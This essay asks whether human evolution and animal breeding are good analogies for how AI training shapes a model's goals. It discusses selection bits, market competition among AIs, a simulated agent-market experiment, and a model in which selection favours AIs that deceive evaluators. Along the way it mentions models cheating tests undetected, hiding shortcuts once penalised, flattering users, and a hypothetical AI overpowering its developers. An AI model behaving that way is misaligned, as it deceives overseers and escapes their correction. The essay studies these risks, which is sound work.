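The strongest version of the argument uses human evolution only to show that the link between what a process selects for and what its products want is complicated and hard to predict, though critics often take the argument to be that evolution failed to instil its goal, so training will fail too. The other premises are about AI. Some unwanted preferences would stay hidden until an AI had reflected on its goals, gained new options or built other AIs, and developers can't correct a preference they haven't noticed. Greater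 ability also brings more ways to satisfy a preference without serving its original purpose, as it did for the chemists. An AI capable of overpowering its developers would have options that it never had in training. Developers can't safely give it a real chance to use those options, and it might recognise a simulated chance as fake.

This version doesn't require gradient descent to work like natural selection. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, says this too. He relies on evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. But a single case can show only that such a mismatch is possible, not how likely it is.

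Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to reproduce human kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of their book's online supplement, they guess that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that this is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. The shortcut worked because their brains were alike, but a language model doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people some other way.

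### What a breeder can choose

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers animal breeding a better comparison than evolution because developers shape training deliberately. He thinks that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and most capable of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, he expects it would break down only far beyond present human abilities. Dogs are an encouraging example, since they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

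*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises a related objection. Evolution has no constant criterion, whereas the developers of an image classifier always select for classifying pictures the way they want. The post argues that if the comparison with evolution holds at all, AIs should be much more likely than humans to do what they were selected for.

Keeping the selection criterion constant makes a large difference. A trait with a steady 1% advantage over a rival increases its odds about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. If the advantage alternates between the two each generation, the odds end where they began. But even a constant criterion can't favor one of two motives that earn the same score.

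Breeding for one trait can also change others. People who bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. This is a correlated response, like the white patches that may have accompanied tameness in the farm foxes. Selection can also leave a conspicuous trait in place if whatever does the selecting can't detect it. Deer are poor at telling orange from green, so a tiger can hide from them despite a coat that people notice at once. A developer's tests may similarly miss some traits.

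Breeders can add criteria, but each one uses up some of the available selection. Keeping one puppy in four provides 2 bits of selection, enough to require two independent traits that each occur in half of the puppies. Requiring thirty such traits in one generation would take 30 bits, which means keeping about one puppy in a billion. AI developers can apply far more selection, but they still have to think of each trait and find a way to measure it.

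The breeder's greatest advantage over natural selection is being able to notice a bad result and correct it. When contraception separated sex from reproduction, no one was overseeing natural selection who could adjust human desires in response. A breeder who hears a pug wheezing can choose different parents next time, and AI developers can likewise change the training data or the reward. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that developers can test a model in environments designed to expose its faults, inspect its internal workings, and train away any general desire for power.

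These differences are real, but revision works only on faults that someone can detect, and it can make faults harder to detect. In Google's small training run, a penalty on discussing shortcuts led the model to leave more of them unmentioned. Success at breeding for one purpose also may not carry over to systems with greater abilities. The LessWrong post that proposed selective breeding as an alternative analogy concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humans with owners that love it more than people could.

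### Where the information is written

Another objection is that evolution shaped human desires only indirectly, by selecting genomes that build brains, which then learn. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares evolution over one generation of animals with gradient descent. The animals perform many billions of learning steps during their lives, and everything they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly shift the balance of traits in the population. Gradient descent instead changes the learner's own weights, and each step starts from the result of the previous one.

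On this view, the genome resembles the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and the reward function, and training resembles learning in a brain. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. This liking looks much less like a failure of training, because the brain learned to want what its reward system rewarded.

Training changes a model's weights directly, whereas evolution shapes a brain indirectly, through the genome. Even so, a gradient step strengthens whatever computations raised the score, so if computations for helping and for pleasing the grader both raised it, the step can strengthen both. Some training is also indirect. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings, then use it to train the language model, much as a genome builds a reward system that then shapes a brain.

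The genome also limits what selection can favour, because selection can act only on variants that exist. No gene encodes the concept of reproductive fitness, which people formulated only recently, so there was probably never a variant that made its carriers want fitness. A pretrained language model, by contrast, already represents concepts such as honesty and human welfare. A motive built on one of these concepts can therefore start with a reasonable share of influence over the model's behaviour, and reward can increase that share.

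This seems the most substantial objection, because it concerns the starting odds, which decide the outcome when rewards are equal. But a pretrained model also has a concept of being graded, which raises the starting odds of reward-seeking too. A model can also understand a motive without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, that one needn't get drunk to predict what drunk people will say.

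### How much information there is

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent writes far more information, and more directly, than evolution did, but they think this makes the outlook worse. By their account, natural selection added only a handful of bits per generation, and everything had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each. Genes that made someone a genuine friend were a simple way to make that person look like a good friend. The genome also had no room for a complete guide to lying, so evolution sometimes produced people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it relies less on such shortcuts.

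The estimate of a "handful" of bits per generation is disputed. It agrees with Worden's limit, but Hledík and colleagues' calculation for humans allows about 600 bits per generation, or 600 million over a million generations. Pretraining still easily exceeds that, since a trillion tokens at 3 bits per token supply up to 3 trillion bits.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a hundredth of what Hledík and colleagues' calculation allows for human evolution. Both figures are upper limits. Even so, if a training signal that carries little information favours simple solutions, reinforcement learning should favour them too, and this is the stage at which developers reward whole courses of action. The simplest solution is likely to be whichever tendency in the pretrained model already fits the rewards. That tendency may not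 be friendliness, and the number of bits doesn't determine which one it is.

### Choosing among finished models

Developers also select in the literal sense when they save many checkpoints, train several versions of a model, test them and release one. Choosing one of 32 candidates supplies at most $\log_2 32=5$ bits of information. If the candidates are nearly identical, as neighbouring checkpoints of one run often are, the choice makes very little difference.

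Suppose 20 of the 32 models cheat openly on tests, 4 cheat without being caught, and 8 are honest. Rejecting the open cheaters uses 1.4 bits and raises the share of undetected cheaters from one eighth to one third. Honest models still outnumber undetected cheaters 2 to 1. The remaining 3.6 bits go into picking one of the 12 survivors, perhaps for its speed or coding scores, and that choice may have nothing to do with honesty.

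Choosing one of 32 candidates for each of ten releases would supply at most 50 bits of information, a tiny amount compared with what the rewards in a long training run supply. Those bits can still matter, because developers can use them to select for traits that training never scored. A single bit can turn an even chance of a trait into a certainty. But this selection can't create a trait, and it will seldom find a rare one. If one candidate in 1,000 has a trait, there is a 97% chance that none of the 32 has it.

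When a company builds its next model from the one it chose, or trains the next model on that model's outputs, the process has heredity as well as variation and differential reproduction. These are Lewontin's three principles, and here the population consists of models rather than sampled outputs.

### Competition in the market

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that Lewontin's principles will apply to AI systems across the economy. In his account, companies will use many different AIs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. An AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed not to break it, so it will tend to outcompete the other. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

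Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the principles are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also satisfies them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing. The outcome of selection depends on who controls reproduction. AI companies also borrow one another's ideas and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes lineages harder to trace and the process less like evolution in the wild.

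Boudry and Friederich argue convincingly that selection doesn't necessarily make AIs selfish, but they don't claim that domestication makes AIs safe. An army, for example, could breed AIs to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that the selective pressures and learning algorithms that shape AI would not induce a desire for domination. It predicts that because people select AI for usefulness, AI systems will be submissive, flatter their users and confirm their unrealistic beliefs. Flattery is indeed a common fault. But showing that nobody selects for a drive for power doesn't rule it out, since unscored traits can spread if they are linked to useful ones.

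A small experiment demonstrates such a link in a real population with heredity. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 unit for every token they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

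| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though the market put no price on it, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The agents never learned the rules of their market, so they could not have schemed to exploit them. In 8 of the 10 runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Going from 20 equally common lineages to one is a change of 4.3 bits.

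The neutral condition separates selection from the effect of rewording, the transmission term in the Price equation. Rewording alone may have made agents more careful, although the rise to 67% was not statistically significant over ten runs. Selection for brevity more than cancelled any such gain. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits already well known to be connected. A buyer could also fix this market by paying for correct answers. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's concern about unpriced traits but provides no evidence about selfishness.

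*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each lineage gets. Average fitness need not rise in this model, because a successful AI might design poor successors. But Harris proves that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. Under these conditions, if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine capability, selection favours both deception and capability.

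Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI would need to be selfish already to deceive its breeders. In Harris's model it doesn't have to be, because deception includes anything that makes evaluators rate a system above its real worth. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the incentive to please human evaluators, but models have also learned to cheat on automatic tests.

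### What the comparison has predicted

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has listed facts about machine learning that evolution would lead one to expect, including these:

| In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| A species adapted to one niche may do badly elsewhere | A model can fit its training data too closely |
| Fitness can't rise if no available small change improves it | Learning stalls when gradients become too small |
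| Mutation rates work best within a broad middle range | So do learning rates |
| Some chemicals poison or sterilise most organisms | Some specially designed inputs fool most models |
| Resistant bacteria lose out where there are no antibiotics | Models trained to resist attacks usually perform worse overall |

Kwa reasonably proposed using such parallels as weak evidence when nothing better is available. But researchers knew all of these facts about machine learning before anyone listed them. A critic in the same discussion argued that even a little knowledge of neural networks makes the comparison unnecessary, and that the brain has a better record because it inspired several techniques that worked. Evolution has also inspired methods, including genetic algorithms and evolution strategies, but those copy selection rather than predict what gradient descent will do.

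The parallels also fail in places. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and nobody seems to have derived this from biology beforehand, though one defender of the comparison later pointed out that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per DNA letter. Evolution and training also differ in what counts as a simple solution. A small mutation can set off a very long chain of events in a growing body, but Llama 3.1 405B can perform only about 500 steps in a row before producing a token, because it has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each.

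The main claim of the evolution comparison is that selecting for a result need not produce a desire for that result. This counts as a prediction because people made it before today's language models existed, and reward hacking and emergent misalignment are consistent with it. However, the claim was too general to predict which unwanted traits would appear, how often, or after what training. Nobody used it to forecast that training a model on insecure code would make it praise dictators. The breeding comparison didn't predict these details either, although it does suggest looking for linked traits.

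Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Researchers could test this by repeating training runs. So far, repeated runs of small models have produced similar general abilities, but sometimes quite different behaviour on details that training didn't target. Those studies compared answers rather than motives, and their models were far less capable than the ones the book is about.
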